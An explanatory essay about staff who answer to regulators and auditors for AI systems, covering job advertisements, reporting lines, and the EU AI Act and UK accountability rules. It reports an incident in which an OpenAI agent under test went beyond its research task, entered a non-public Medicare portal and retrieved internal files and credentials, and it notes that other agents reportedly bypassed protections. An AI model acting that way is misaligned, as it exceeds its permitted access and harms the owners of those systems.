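# People Who Answer for AI Systems to Auditors and Regulators, and How Long the Job May Last

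## What it means to answer for an automated system

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) systems have to explain them to outsiders such as data protection authorities, financial supervisors, auditors and official inquiries. Some companies employ people to do this, under titles such as AI compliance officer or regulatory counsel. Here, "liaison" describes anyone whose job is to answer for an automated system to auditors or regulators, whatever their title. The work gets harder with AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps with little human direction. An agent can do things that nobody at the company asked for or saw at the time.

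### A hearing in Sydney

On 6 October 2026 Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, appeared before a committee of Australia's parliament to explain what one of the company's agents had done. He opened with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). In June OpenAI had given an unreleased model a research question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model was meant to work from published statistics, but it got into the non-public side of a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files. This account of the incident is OpenAI's own, as reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

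OpenAI's security team had a record of the intrusion by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff saw the message about 35 hours later, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The email ended "Best, OpenAI Security Team", with no person's name, as the Hungarian news site Qubit noted in *„Üdv, az OpenAI biztonsági csapata”* (2026).

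The committee asked why the warning took so long. Kwon replied that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Aaron Violi, a Liberal member of parliament, then asked whether staff had used AI to write the email. Kwon did not think so and offered to check. Guardian Australia later reported that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI for parts of the text, and that humans had reviewed and sent it. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI* relays both the exchange and the report. The email also reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's later public statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved.

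Kwon was answering for an agent he had presumably never directed and an email he had presumably never seen in draft, and his answer about the email seems to have been wrong. Liaisons face the same predicament with regulators, though Kwon is not a liaison and was answering to a parliament.

The everyday version of this work draws less attention. In October 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, confirmed that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent testing and deployment of agents, some of which had reportedly bypassed protections and got into outside systems. Someone at each company has to reply, and the public will probably never learn who. An earlier, public exchange at South Africa's Media and Digital Platforms Market Inquiry came close to the core of the job, because lawyers had to explain on the record a system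 that engineers had built. Two of OpenAI's in-house lawyers, Haidee Schwartz and Nora Puckett, described how ChatGPT came about and how it works, and Puckett told the inquiry that a model keeps no access to its training data once training ends, as Ledwaba reported in *Open AI's ChatGPT surprises founders with mass adoption*.

### Who counts as a liaison

A liaison meets three conditions:

- The person faces a questioner from outside the firm, or one inside it who is independent of the work, such as an internal auditor.
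- The person answers for actions they did not take themselves.
- The person holds this as a job and has not fallen into it by accident.

Each condition excludes some people. A product manager who explains a failure to her own boss is not answering to an independent questioner. A doctor who tells an inquest why she followed a diagnostic program's advice is defending her own decision. An engineer whom a regulator summons once, because his name was on the code, is only a witness. Kwon meets the conditions about the questioner and the actions, but he was there because the affair had grown big enough to need somebody senior, and answering for agents is at most a small part of a chief strategy officer's job.

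### Answerability, liability and authority

In everyday use, being "accountable" for a system conflates three things, though a person can have one without the others. Answerability is the duty to explain what a system did and why, and to take questions about it. Liability is exposure to legal penalties or damages for what the system did. Authority is the power to change, restrict or stop it.

Suppose a lender uses an AI agent to chase overdue debts, and the agent starts phoning people at midnight. The lender's regulatory counsel writes to the consumer regulator and answers its follow-up questions. She has only answerability, because she can't change the calling hours and won't be fined as long as she tells the truth. The engineer on call that night has authority, since he can shut the agent down in a minute, but regulators don't know who he is and his employer will pay any damages.

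A person can be liable for an automated system without being able to control or explain it. *Humans in the Loop*, a 2023 law review article by Crootof, Kaminski and Price on people who share decisions with algorithms, cites sixteen instances found by the US road safety regulator in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. The driver may face the lawsuit, despite having no usable control in that second and being in no position to explain the software. The article uses an existing term, "liability sponge", for people who bear the legal and moral consequences in this way. Madeleine Elish's "moral crumple zone" is a similar idea, describing a person who takes the blame for a failure of an automated system over which they had little control. Under the article's own test, it is fair to hold a person responsible only if they have the power, information, judgment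 and time to make the final decision.

A liaison rarely has all of that. Regulators mostly address the organisation. The ICO's William Malcolm wrote on 24 November 2026 that organisations offering AI agents to consumers must be able to demonstrate, on an ongoing basis, how they comply with data protection law. *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026) does not say which person should demonstrate this, or how much power that person should have over the agent.

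### The neighbouring jobs

An operator approves, corrects or watches a system's individual outputs while it runs. The liaison usually gets involved later and has to speak about thousands of outputs at once, most of which no one looked at.

The engineer who owns the system has a different role. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO has suggested organisations register each agent to an owner and give it a defined purpose and a set of permissions. Such an owner knows what the agent may do, and an owner who is an engineer can normally change the agent. The liaison goes to the owner for facts. In a small company one person may do both jobs, which is convenient but means that the person explaining a failure may also have caused it.

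Auditors question the people who answer for a system. They are independent of the work and check it against a standard. They may be internal, meaning employed by the firm, or external. Outside evaluators, who test what an AI system can do and how it misbehaves, are also independent, but they only have to explain their own measurements, not the firm's conduct. Regulators may still question them about their own part. The ICO sent its enquiries about agent testing to the companies and to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models.

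Lobbyists argue about what the rules should be, whereas a liaison explains how the firm stands under the existing rules. In Sydney, Dave Orr, head of safeguards at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, told the committee that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government sites and found none. Jeff Bleich, Anthropic's special envoy, said that the company had never tried to dictate copyright law to Australia. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports both statements. Orr's was close to a liaison's work, and Bleich's was closer to a lobbyist's. Kwon did some of both, since he also said that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of such incidents.

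An accountable senior executive differs from a liaison in being able to make promises. Kwon could tell the committee that OpenAI would now notify affected parties at once, even with partial information, and that it was reviewing tests going back to November 2025. A liaison can describe these measures, but usually someone else has to agree to them first.

### Two borderline cases

A remote assistant for driverless cars works in a control room and advises a car when its software cannot resolve a situation, such as a flooded street. This is an operator's work, because it shapes one car's next move and no outsider is asking anything. But suppose the car has stopped across a junction and a police officer asks the assistant, over the car's speaker, why the car will not move. An outside authority is now questioning the assistant about something the software did, and taking such calls may well be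 in the job description. During the call, the assistant comes very close to meeting the definition. It seems more sensible to go by the main purpose of the post, and to reserve the word "liaison" for whoever the company sends when the transport regulator asks about that month's stoppages. Still, the line is blurry, and a firm could move it by changing which staff are scheduled for which duties.

The lawyer who signs a court filing that an AI system drafted is an easier case. If the filing cites judgments that do not exist, the judge will question her, but her signature made the document her own statement, and she is answering for having signed it. She also has all three of the things distinguished above, since she must explain, may face sanctions and could have refused to file. She is not a liaison, but her firm's head of risk might be, if that person regularly explains to courts or professional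 bodies how the firm's lawyers use the drafting tool. The same distinction applies to OpenAI's email to Services Australia. The staff who reviewed the text and sent it were in the signing lawyer's position, and Kwon, who was asked about it weeks later, was in the head of risk's.

### The three lines

Large firms, especially banks, tend to divide risk management among three groups of staff, called lines. The first line runs the business and includes the managers and engineers who deploy AI agents. The second line, made up of compliance and risk staff, sets and tests controls, which are procedures or technical measures meant to prevent or detect failures, such as approval steps or log checks. The third line, internal audit, checks the work of the other two.

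At the lender with the midnight phone calls, the collections department decides to let the agent call debtors. Compliance staff require a block on calls after 8 p.m. and test it every month. Internal audit checks whether the tests took place and whether they would have caught a failure. Answering a regulator's letter about the calls requires facts from all three groups, but the liaison fits most naturally in compliance, whose staff know the controls and did not build the agent.

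*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into three layers that partly resemble the three lines: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of how the system behaves over many tasks, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. In its example of compliance oversight, a hospital compliance officer uses patient reports to order the retraining of a model. Unlike the three lines, which group people by their distance from the business, these layers group them by what they watch, and none clearly corresponds to internal audit.

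### Nine reasons to have a human there

Crootof and her co-authors complain that lawmakers often put a person into an automated process without saying what the person is for. They list nine possible purposes, which can overlap.

| Role | What the human is there to do | Does a liaison fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, fit the result to the case, counteract bias | No |
| Resilience | Take over, or stop the system, when it fails | No |
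| Justificatory | Give reasons, so that people can accept or contest the decision | Yes |
| Dignitary | Spare people the indignity of a purely mechanical judgment | No |
| Accountability | Carry liability or censure | In part |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | Sometimes |
| Friction | Slow the process down | No |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | Not as its purpose |
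| Interface | Link the system to the people who deal with it | Yes |

The typology covers a liaison only if read loosely. Crootof and her co-authors define a human in the loop as someone involved in a particular decision, and a person who answers questions months later is not. They concede that several of the roles serve purposes outside the decision, and they treat the interface role as an edge case because a person who only reports a result may just appear to be in the loop.

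A liaison explains a system's errors but does not correct them. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and begin garnishing their wages with no human involved. An audit found an error rate of 93 percent. Even when a human had reviewed the accusations, 44 percent were wrong. Reviewers are there to correct errors, though they did so poorly here. A liaison could have told the auditors how the errors came about, but only after the agency had taken people's money.

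A liaison's main job is to give reasons, but Crootof and colleagues warn that an explanation is little more than a rationalisation after the fact unless the person giving it understands how the algorithm reached its result. A liaison also fills the more modest interface role, translating for a regulator much as the tax adviser in one of their examples translates a program's jargon for a client. The accountability role fits only partly, because it concerns who bears liability or censure, and a liaison may owe an explanation without bearing either. The last role is the stand-in, whose presence shows only that the firm has done something. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are currently stand-ins, and there is no obvious reason why liaisons would be an exception.

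### In the loop, on the loop, or neither

Whether a liaison also oversees the system depends on what they can do to it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define being "in" or "on" the loop by a person's causal role. A human is in the loop, like a gate, if the process can produce no effective decision without their contribution. A human is on the loop, like a switch, if the process runs by default and they can step in to prevent or change what it does. Someone whose approval a computer needs before it acts is therefore in the loop, but the same person would be on the loop if the computer went ahead unless they vetoed the action within thirty seconds.

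Oversight requires more than either position. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. A clerk who clicks "approve" on everything is in the loop but does not meet this definition.

Their scheme excludes auditing after the event, and a liaison who only replies to letters also falls outside it. But their on-the-loop category covers a person who reviews a system's logs every day or week and can get its settings changed, even though the changes come too late for the decisions in the logs. A liaison with that power is on the loop and, with the right preparation, may count as an overseer. Gaube and colleagues similarly define oversight as requiring people who monitor and intervene, and they warn that giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm creates an illusion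 of control. Two jobs with the same description could therefore differ in whether the person hired oversees the system.

The liaison's job may remain as a form of human oversight however capable the machines become, or people may do it only until software can.

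## What the job consists of and where it sits in a firm

AI companies describe this work most concretely in their job advertisements. An advertisement shows what the company thought it needed and which department it had in mind, though it leaves things out and the person hired may end up doing something else.

### What the advertisements ask for

In 2026 Anthropic was looking for an *AI Compliance Officer* in Dublin to run its compliance with laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The officer is an "accountable reviewer of regulator-facing documentation". She keeps a log of the company's dealings with regulators, coordinates its replies, and regularly reports to the board on the state of the compliance programme. She also leads the preparation for audits and inspections, which largely means having the right documents ready. *AI governance auditing explained* (2026), an article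 from Wolters Kluwer, which sells audit software, advises internal auditors to ask for policies, committee minutes, risk assessments, lists of the AI systems in use, validation reports and monitoring dashboards.

Most of the officer's other duties concern controls. She links each control to the legal obligation behind it and has it tested at set intervals. If a control requires a safety test before each release, for example, she checks whether somebody ran the test and kept the result. She does not monitor what Claude, Anthropic's model, writes to its users.

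Anthropic requires experience with compliance in a regulated industry, such as finance or medical devices, and with dealing directly with regulators. It prefers, but does not require, familiarity with how AI systems work, "even from a non-technical background". So someone could move into this job from a medical device company knowing little about language models. Anthropic's choice may be reasonable, since experience with inspectors is probably harder to teach than the basics of AI, but such a hire will depend on engineers for many of the facts in the documents they review.

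The officer may have some power to stop a model, though Anthropic mentions none. She is supposed to run some second-line controls herself, and if one of them required her approval for a release, she could hold it up. Anthropic does not list these controls.

In September 2026, OpenAI was advertising for a *Senior Counsel, AI & Product Compliance*, a lawyer with at least ten years' experience. This lawyer is the company's main legal expert on the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, and on British and European rules for online platforms. Most of the work is turning these laws into requirements that product teams can follow. The last duty listed is supporting dealings with regulators, and only "as needed". OpenAI doesn't mention any power to stop a model either.

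A different team at OpenAI gets involved when a regulator asks questions. OpenAI's *Senior Counsel, Litigation & Regulatory* (2026) advises on informal inquiries and investigations, helps answer requests for information, and prepares employees to testify in court or appear before regulators. This is closer to a liaison's job than the compliance post is, although the lawyer may let the employees speak to the regulator.

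Anthropic divides the work too. Its *Regulatory Counsel, Content & Frontier AI Regulation*, also in Dublin, engages with EU regulators. The same job seems to include turning Anthropic's compliance positions into submissions and relaying the regulators' expectations within the company. In the United States, its *Regulatory Counsel, AI Regulation* handles model documentation and incident-reporting requirements. California and EU law both require frontier developers to report incidents, as Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*. Anthropic limits the US role to "non-contentious" engagement, so someone else presumably takes over if a regulator turns hostile.

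Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a similar lawyer, the *Product Counsel, AI Regulatory, DeepMind*, who must have worked on AI for at least two years. It also recruits for a role closer to engineering, the *GenAI Technical Engagement Lead, DeepMind*, on a team that translates technical plans for model development to support policy and regulatory work. The laboratory prefers candidates who have contributed to model development, including as communications specialists. An engineer in this post could probably explain a model's behaviour better than Anthropic's compliance officer, but might be worse at noticing when an explanation commits the company to something.

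| Post | Department | Dealings with regulators | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI Compliance Officer | Integrity and compliance | Keeps the log, reviews documents, leads inspection readiness | €200,000 to €255,000 |
| OpenAI, Senior Counsel, AI & Product Compliance | Legal | Supports them "as needed" | $330,000 to $366,000, plus equity |
| OpenAI, Senior Counsel, Litigation & Regulatory | Legal | Inquiries, requests for information, preparing employees | $297,000 to $330,000, plus equity |
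| Google DeepMind, Product Counsel, AI Regulatory | Legal | Supports regulatory and litigation matters | $344,000 to $383,000, plus bonus and equity |

The salaries are hard to compare because the three American posts are for lawyers and come with equity. At these companies, one person probably keeps the record of a regulator's questions, another writes the answers and a third understands the system.

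### One request, from arrival to closure

Suppose the lender whose AI agent phoned debtors at midnight gets a letter from the consumer regulator in early June. The regulator wants to know how many calls the agent made after 8 p.m. between March and May, why it made them, and what the lender has done about them. The lender has fifteen working days to reply. Its liaison works in the compliance department and has no technical training.

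She logs the letter and works out what it covers. The lender's own agent chases overdue personal loans, and an outside supplier runs a second agent for credit cards. The regulator has had complaints only about loans and doesn't know about the second agent, and its letter asks about "your collections agent", in the singular. The collections managers know about both agents. If the liaison doesn't ask them, or decides that the singular means she needn't cover the second agent, her reply will leave out a large share of the calls. She could phone the regulator's case officer to ask what he meant, though his answer might double her work. She could also check the lender's register of AI systems, if it has one. Wolters Kluwer recommends that such registers include suppliers' systems, because many companies use AI through their suppliers without fully realising it.

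Next she asks the engineers to stop deleting records. The lender keeps phone records for a year but the agent's step-by-step logs for only thirty days. So for March and April she can find out that the agent rang somebody at 00.14, but not what instruction it was following. The supplier holds the second agent's logs, and its contract may not oblige it to hand them over. She may be tempted to explain all three months from the May logs, but that would assume nobody had changed the agent in between.

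Then she asks the engineers whether the block on late calls was working, and the one who maintains it says yes. He is telling the truth, since the block checks when the agent queues a call and refuses anything queued after 8 p.m. In March, however, a colleague of his allowed the agent to retry unanswered calls, and retries don't go through the block again. The agent could queue a call at 7.50 p.m., get no answer and try again at midnight. Each engineer knows half of this, and to connect the halves the liaison has to ask which time the block checks. Someone without technical training may not think to ask that. Engineers may also keep quiet to protect themselves or each other, but here she can get a misleading answer even if nobody intends to mislead her.

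Her own department has made the mistake easier to make. Every month, compliance staff try to queue a call after 8 p.m., the block stops it, and they record a pass. With three passes in front of her when she starts drafting, the obvious thing to write is that the lender blocks calls after 8 p.m. and that the block passed every test. Both statements are true, but together they would mislead the regulator. She also has to decide what counts as a call. The phone records contain 900 late attempts, of which debtors answered 140, and the head of collections would prefer to count only those 140.

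Suppose she does find the retry function and puts it in the draft, which then goes to the legal department. The lawyers know what the lender could be fined for, but they don't know how the agent works. They may cut a sentence for a good reason, such as that it guesses at a cause. They may also turn "we no longer have the logs for March" into "we have found no evidence of a fault in March", which sounds much better but leaves out that the logs are gone. OpenAI's statement about credentials in its email to Services Australia shows how bad such a phrase can look later.

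A senior manager has to approve the reply before it goes out. He has an afternoon for twelve pages, and he knows the facts only from the draft. Wolters Kluwer warns that an officer who approves an AI system's recommendation without real review is still accountable for the decision but may be unable to defend it. The same is true of a manager who approves a letter, whether people or software wrote it. An "accountable reviewer" of the kind Anthropic wants could help, but only if the draft gives the source of each figure, so that the reviewer can check the 900 against the phone records.

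The regulator writes back asking for the monthly test records and a conversation with the engineer who added the retries. He now matters more than the liaison, because he can explain from memory what she can only repeat. At a company organised like OpenAI, a lawyer would prepare him first. Preparation can help an engineer who has never met a regulator stick to what he knows, but it can also teach him to answer so narrowly that the regulator has to guess what to ask next. If his account contradicts the first reply, the liaison has to correct that reply, and the people who approved it may resist.

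The liaison logs the fixes that other teams have promised. The engineers will make the block check the time again just before each call, and compliance will add retries to its monthly test. She needs the result of the new test before she closes the entry, because a letter from the regulator saying it has no further questions would end the correspondence without showing whether the late calls have stopped. Somebody still has to ask the supplier whether its agent retries calls too.

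### Whom the liaison reports to

The lender's liaison could get the test records in a minute because her own department made them, but she had to ask other people for everything about the agent. A liaison in another department might have had information about the agent at hand and needed to ask for the test records.

The most detailed figures on reporting lines cover AI governance staff in general. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) draws on a spring 2024 survey by the IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance, which received about 670 responses from 45 countries and territories. Credo AI, which co-published the report, sells AI governance software. In 23 percent of cases, the most senior AI governance employee ultimately reported to the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer. Another 17 percent reported to the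 chief executive, 14 percent to the chief information officer and 7 percent to the chief compliance officer.

A liaison in the legal department hears about disputes early, and in many countries legal privilege lets engineers speak to her frankly. Lawyers also know how much harm a careless sentence can do. But their job is to protect the company, so although they must not mislead a regulator, they have little reason to volunteer anything. A liaison who reports to the general counsel will struggle to send a reply that he thinks discloses too much.

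The compliance department has less of a stake in either the product or its legal defence. Anthropic's officer reports to the head of integrity and compliance and also presents to the board, so she has some chance to raise a problem over her manager's head. But the department is distant from the engineers, and some companies try to reduce that distance by placing people closer to the systems. IBM has compliance specialists in its business units who help to assess new AI systems, and the Canadian telecoms company TELUS gives special training to "data stewards" in each part of the business, as Fuelle and Sentinella describe. These people probably notice a new retry function sooner than head office would, but they may find it harder to object because they work alongside the managers who wanted it.

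A safety team can offer better access to the technical facts. At Cohere, which builds AI models for businesses, a single team leads AI governance and brings together safety researchers, lawyers, and policy and compliance staff. Google DeepMind's *Governance Manager, Frontier AI Safety and Policy, DeepMind* links outside regulation to the laboratory's safety and security teams. A liaison there can talk to the people who tested the model and perhaps read the raw results. But when a regulator asks whether the tests were good enough, the liaison has to judge the work of her closest colleagues. The Google DeepMind manager also helps decide which criteria auditors should meet, what access they should get and what position the laboratory takes on regulation. Some of that is lobbying, and an auditor might well be uneasy about relying on the same person for access.

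Even a safety team can't see everything. Cohere lets customers run its models on their own machines without giving Cohere access to their data, so a regulator with a question about one of those systems would need the customer's records.

The liaison would get her facts fastest in a product team. She could be in the meeting where somebody proposes that the agent retry unanswered calls. But she would work for the manager who wants the feature launched, and who may have to approve the letter explaining what went wrong with it. Few companies seem to choose this arrangement, as only 2 percent of the IAPP's respondents named the chief product officer. The product lawyers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind look like a compromise, since they work closely with product teams but belong to the legal department.

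Reporting straight to the board or the chief executive protects a liaison from the managers in between. But it gives her little information, because directors mostly see summaries, and 32 percent of respondents said that their board's poor understanding of AI governance made reporting harder. A direct line to the chief executive may also mean less than it seems, because a small company may have no managers in between. Companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue made up 20 percent of the sample but 37 percent of those with this reporting line.

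Fuelle and Sentinella prefer to put AI governance in the privacy department or in ethics and compliance, partly because respondents there were more confident that their organisation could comply with the EU AI Act (74 percent for ethics and compliance and 67 percent for privacy, compared with 36 percent for IT). Where internal audit was in charge, 38 percent were not confident at all, and the report takes this as a sign that audit is a poor choice.

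This is weak evidence. People can be confident and wrong, and auditors may be less confident because they have checked. The audit group also seems to have been tiny, since its percentages in a related table are all multiples of one eighth. The 38 percent may well be three respondents out of eight. Schellman's *Enterprise Reality* (2026), a survey of more than 500 leaders of American companies, gives another reason to distrust confidence. It found that 74 percent thought they could pass an AI compliance audit today, but only 27 percent called their AI governance programme fully mature. Schellman sells audits, so it has an interest in the result.

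Reporting lines can also change for reasons that have little to do with which department suits the work. At Randstad, a staffing company, AI governance moved gradually from IT to privacy and compliance after the chief technology officer left. The compliance department looks like the best of these places for a liaison if it has regular access to the board and she can read the logs without first asking the people who built the system.

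### How many such jobs there are

Nobody seems to have counted liaison posts. The available figures cover AI governance jobs, a much wider category that also includes writing internal policies, assessing risks, training staff and testing models. Many people in these jobs may never deal with a regulator.

Demand for this wider class is growing. AI governance roles grew by 17 percent in 2025, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, discussed in Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. The AI Workforce Consortium, a research group led by the network equipment maker Cisco, found that AI risk-and-governance specialist was the fastest-growing of 50 IT jobs in rich countries, Mint reported. But these specialists typically try to stop AI systems from leaking data or crashing a company's operations, and someone else may have to explain any failures. The research firm Axial Search analysed 146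 AI governance job advertisements from November 2024 to January 2025 and found that consulting and professional services firms had placed 51 percent of them, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Presumably, people in those jobs mostly advise clients, and few answer for their own employer's systems.

Tech Jacks Solutions also repeats the statistic that 98.5 percent of organisations need more AI governance professionals. It comes from the IAPP's 2024 survey, in which only 10 of 671 respondents said they would need no additional staff in the next twelve months. But an organisation can meet that need by giving an existing employee another duty, and only 8 percent of respondents said theirs was recruiting AI governance professionals. Fuelle and Sentinella themselves saw no indication that the teams, most of them small, would grow significantly in 2025. Where the privacy or legal department was in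 charge, about two thirds of organisations had an AI governance budget of less than $100,000, which is under a third of the lowest salary OpenAI offers its compliance counsel.

The number of people asking the questions is also growing. *The AI boom's quiet hiring spree*, by Pave, which sells pay data, draws on data from more than 9,000 companies. Internal auditors' share of jobs rose from 0.057 percent in October 2023 to 0.089 percent, and companies were paying a premium of almost 14 percent for experienced new hires. Pave credits AI for this, but its figures can't show that because internal auditors check many things besides AI. Still, those who do check AI systems will need somebody to answer their questions.

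The person who answers for an AI system often has another job already. IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* is based on a survey of more than 1,600 people in over 60 countries, conducted in March and April 2025. About 36 percent of them had AI responsibilities, and 98 percent of that group also worked on privacy, according to a summary by the software vendor Captain Compliance, *IAPP Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*. The IAPP found that average total pay across privacy, AI governance and cybersecurity roles was $200,000, and that people who had taken on additional digital governance duties earned 16 percent more than those who had not.

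Privacy teams appear to be shrinking. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for its *State of Privacy 2026* and found that the median team had five people, down from eight a year earlier. If these smaller teams also take on AI, each person may have more questions to answer.

The largest laboratories can employ specialists. Anthropic earlier advertised a compliance post that combined AI regulation with privacy, content moderation, online safety and copyright, but its officer in Dublin will handle only AI regulation and will eventually have a small team.

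## When the law requires a person and when it requires only an answer

Few AI laws mention anyone whose job is to talk to regulators. Most place a duty on the company and let it decide who does the work. Some require a contact the authorities can write to, but the contact may be a company. A few require a person in a particular post, but usually to do something other than answer regulators, such as watch a system or run a department.

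The liaison's job may last longer where a statute requires a human being, because a company can't give the post to software until lawmakers change the statute. If the statute requires only a truthful answer by a certain date, the company can cut the staff who prepare the answer as soon as it trusts something else to prepare it.

### When the EU's rules begin

The strictest parts of the EU AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because the Act lists their use, such as screening job applicants or scoring people's creditworthiness. Others are safety components of regulated products such as lifts. Companies originally had until August 2026 or August 2027 to comply, depending on the system. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, moved the deadline to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated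 products.

Many companies will have even longer to comply. If a system is on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A recruitment agency that bought screening software in 2026 and never received a major update might therefore have no duty under these rules for years.

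Makers of general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, have had obligations since August 2025. The authorities could enforce them from August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

### Posts that only a human being can fill

Article 14 of the AI Act mainly governs how high-risk AI systems are designed. It applies to the provider, the company that develops such a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the system can be "effectively overseen by natural persons", meaning human beings rather than companies, while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation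 bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

Deployers, the companies that use high-risk systems, must appoint people to oversee them, a duty that Article 14 does not itself impose. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give these people the support they need. The recruitment agency would therefore need a person with the power to reject the software's ranking of candidates. It would also have to keep any system logs it controls for at least six months. Debt collection is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but for most systems that are on the list, the lender's thirty-day retention period would be too short.

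McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that "Nobody says who exactly the person is." She is right that the Act gives no job title, and Article 26 expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. She also observes that companies tend to use somebody they already had, sometimes a former employee rehired as a contractor. Article 26 doesn't prevent this, but the Act is fairly specific about what the person must be able to do, and a contractor who can't reject a recommendation wouldn't qualify.

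In one case the Act requires at least two people. If a company uses AI to identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd, it may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt the police and migration, border and asylum authorities from this requirement.

These people deal with the system while it runs, so none of them is a liaison. Suppose the authority that enforces the Act asks the recruitment agency how it used the software in March. The agency must cooperate, but it can let anyone write the reply. The Act guarantees nothing to whoever has to explain the system later, though it does guarantee authority to the person who watches it. In a small company, one person may do both jobs and would then have far more power than most liaisons.

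British financial regulation comes closer to requiring a liaison. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and covered most other financial firms by the end of 2019, people need a regulator's approval before they take certain senior posts. The regulator is the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) or, for some posts in banks and insurers, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank of England. Every senior manager has a statement of responsibilities that sets out which parts of the business they answer for, so when an AI system goes wrong, the regulator can look up whose area it was in. At a large bank, one senior manager will normally be responsible for technology. Many firms must also have an approved head of compliance, who probably has more contact with the FCA than anyone else in the firm.

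To hold a senior manager liable under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the regulator has to show that the firm broke a rule in an area she was responsible for. It must also show that she failed to take the steps that someone in her position "could reasonably be expected to take" to prevent or end the breach. People in the industry call this the "reasonable steps" test. The test depends on the job, so the regulator would expect more technical curiosity from a bank's head of technology than from its head of marketing.

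Suppose the lender with the midnight phone calls is British, and its operations director is the senior manager responsible for collections. The FCA could take an interest in her even if she didn't write the code or know about the retry function. Saying that software made the calls would be a weak defence. She might have a decent defence if she had made sure that someone tested the block on late calls every month, and had read the results. The FCA could respond that she should also have made the engineers report changes to the agent, since the retry function went live without a new test.

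Stephen Lovell of Vixio, which sells regulatory technology, argues in FinTech Global's *Who is the owner of compliance decisions in automated systems?* that automation changes how a firm gathers and processes information, but responsibility stays with the firm, the accountable senior manager and ultimately the board. This is one vendor's reading of the rules, but it fits the statute, which makes no exception for decisions made by machines.

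A senior manager can send somebody else to answer the regulator's questions, but that person has a duty too. The FCA's conduct rules require nearly everyone who works at a regulated firm, apart from support staff such as caterers and receptionists, to be "open and cooperative" with regulators. The FCA can fine individuals who break these rules. It therefore can't fine the lender's liaison just because the agent rang people at midnight, but it could fine her if she knew about the second agent and deliberately left it out of her reply.

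Certified staff rank below the senior managers. The firm must certify at least once a year that they are fit and proper for their jobs, but they don't need the regulator's approval. They include people who approve the use of a trading algorithm or a significant change to one, and people with significant responsibility for monitoring whether it still complies with the rules. The engineer who let the lender's agent retry unanswered calls doesn't fall into either group, because the agent doesn't trade.

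The FCA intends to leave the Senior Managers Regime unchanged after its Mills Review of AI in July 2026, according to a law-firm note on Mondaq. The note predicted that the FCA would clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI, and would publish examples of good and poor practice later in 2026. These examples could matter a good deal to senior managers, because "reasonable steps" is a flexible standard and a manager who has never overseen an AI agent has few precedents to go by.

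### Contacts who may be companies

The AI Act does require something very like a liaison from providers outside the EU, who must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they offer a high-risk system there. The European Commission's *Article 22* allows the authorities to address the representative "in addition to or instead of the provider". The representative must check that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and must keep it available for ten years. The representative must also give an authority the information it needs, including any logs that the provider controls, and cooperate when the authorities take action over the system.

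This could be a liaison's job description, but no individual has to be employed to do it. The representative may be "a natural or legal person", according to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 22*, and a legal person is normally a company. An American developer could presumably appoint its own subsidiary in Dublin, or pay a firm that represents many providers at once. A person will still have to handle the correspondence, for now, but the Act leaves that to the representative.

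The Act gives the representative one duty that no ordinary employee has. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must end its mandate and immediately tell the authority why. The lender's liaison could only argue when her lawyers wanted to soften a draft, but a representative could say that it would have to resign and explain its reasons to the regulator. It is unclear how often representatives will resign, since an independent firm would lose a client and a subsidiary would have to report its own parent.

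Representatives may also be fined themselves, as Friedl (2025), a lawyer writing for the firm Taylor Wessing, points out. The maximum for breaching their obligations under Article 22 is €15 million or, for a business, 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher (artificialintelligenceact.eu). An individual doing this work outside a company would take a considerable risk, especially as Article 22 gives them no power to change or stop the system. A provider that appoints nobody may also be fined, and if it doesn't correct this, the authorities can restrict or ban its system.

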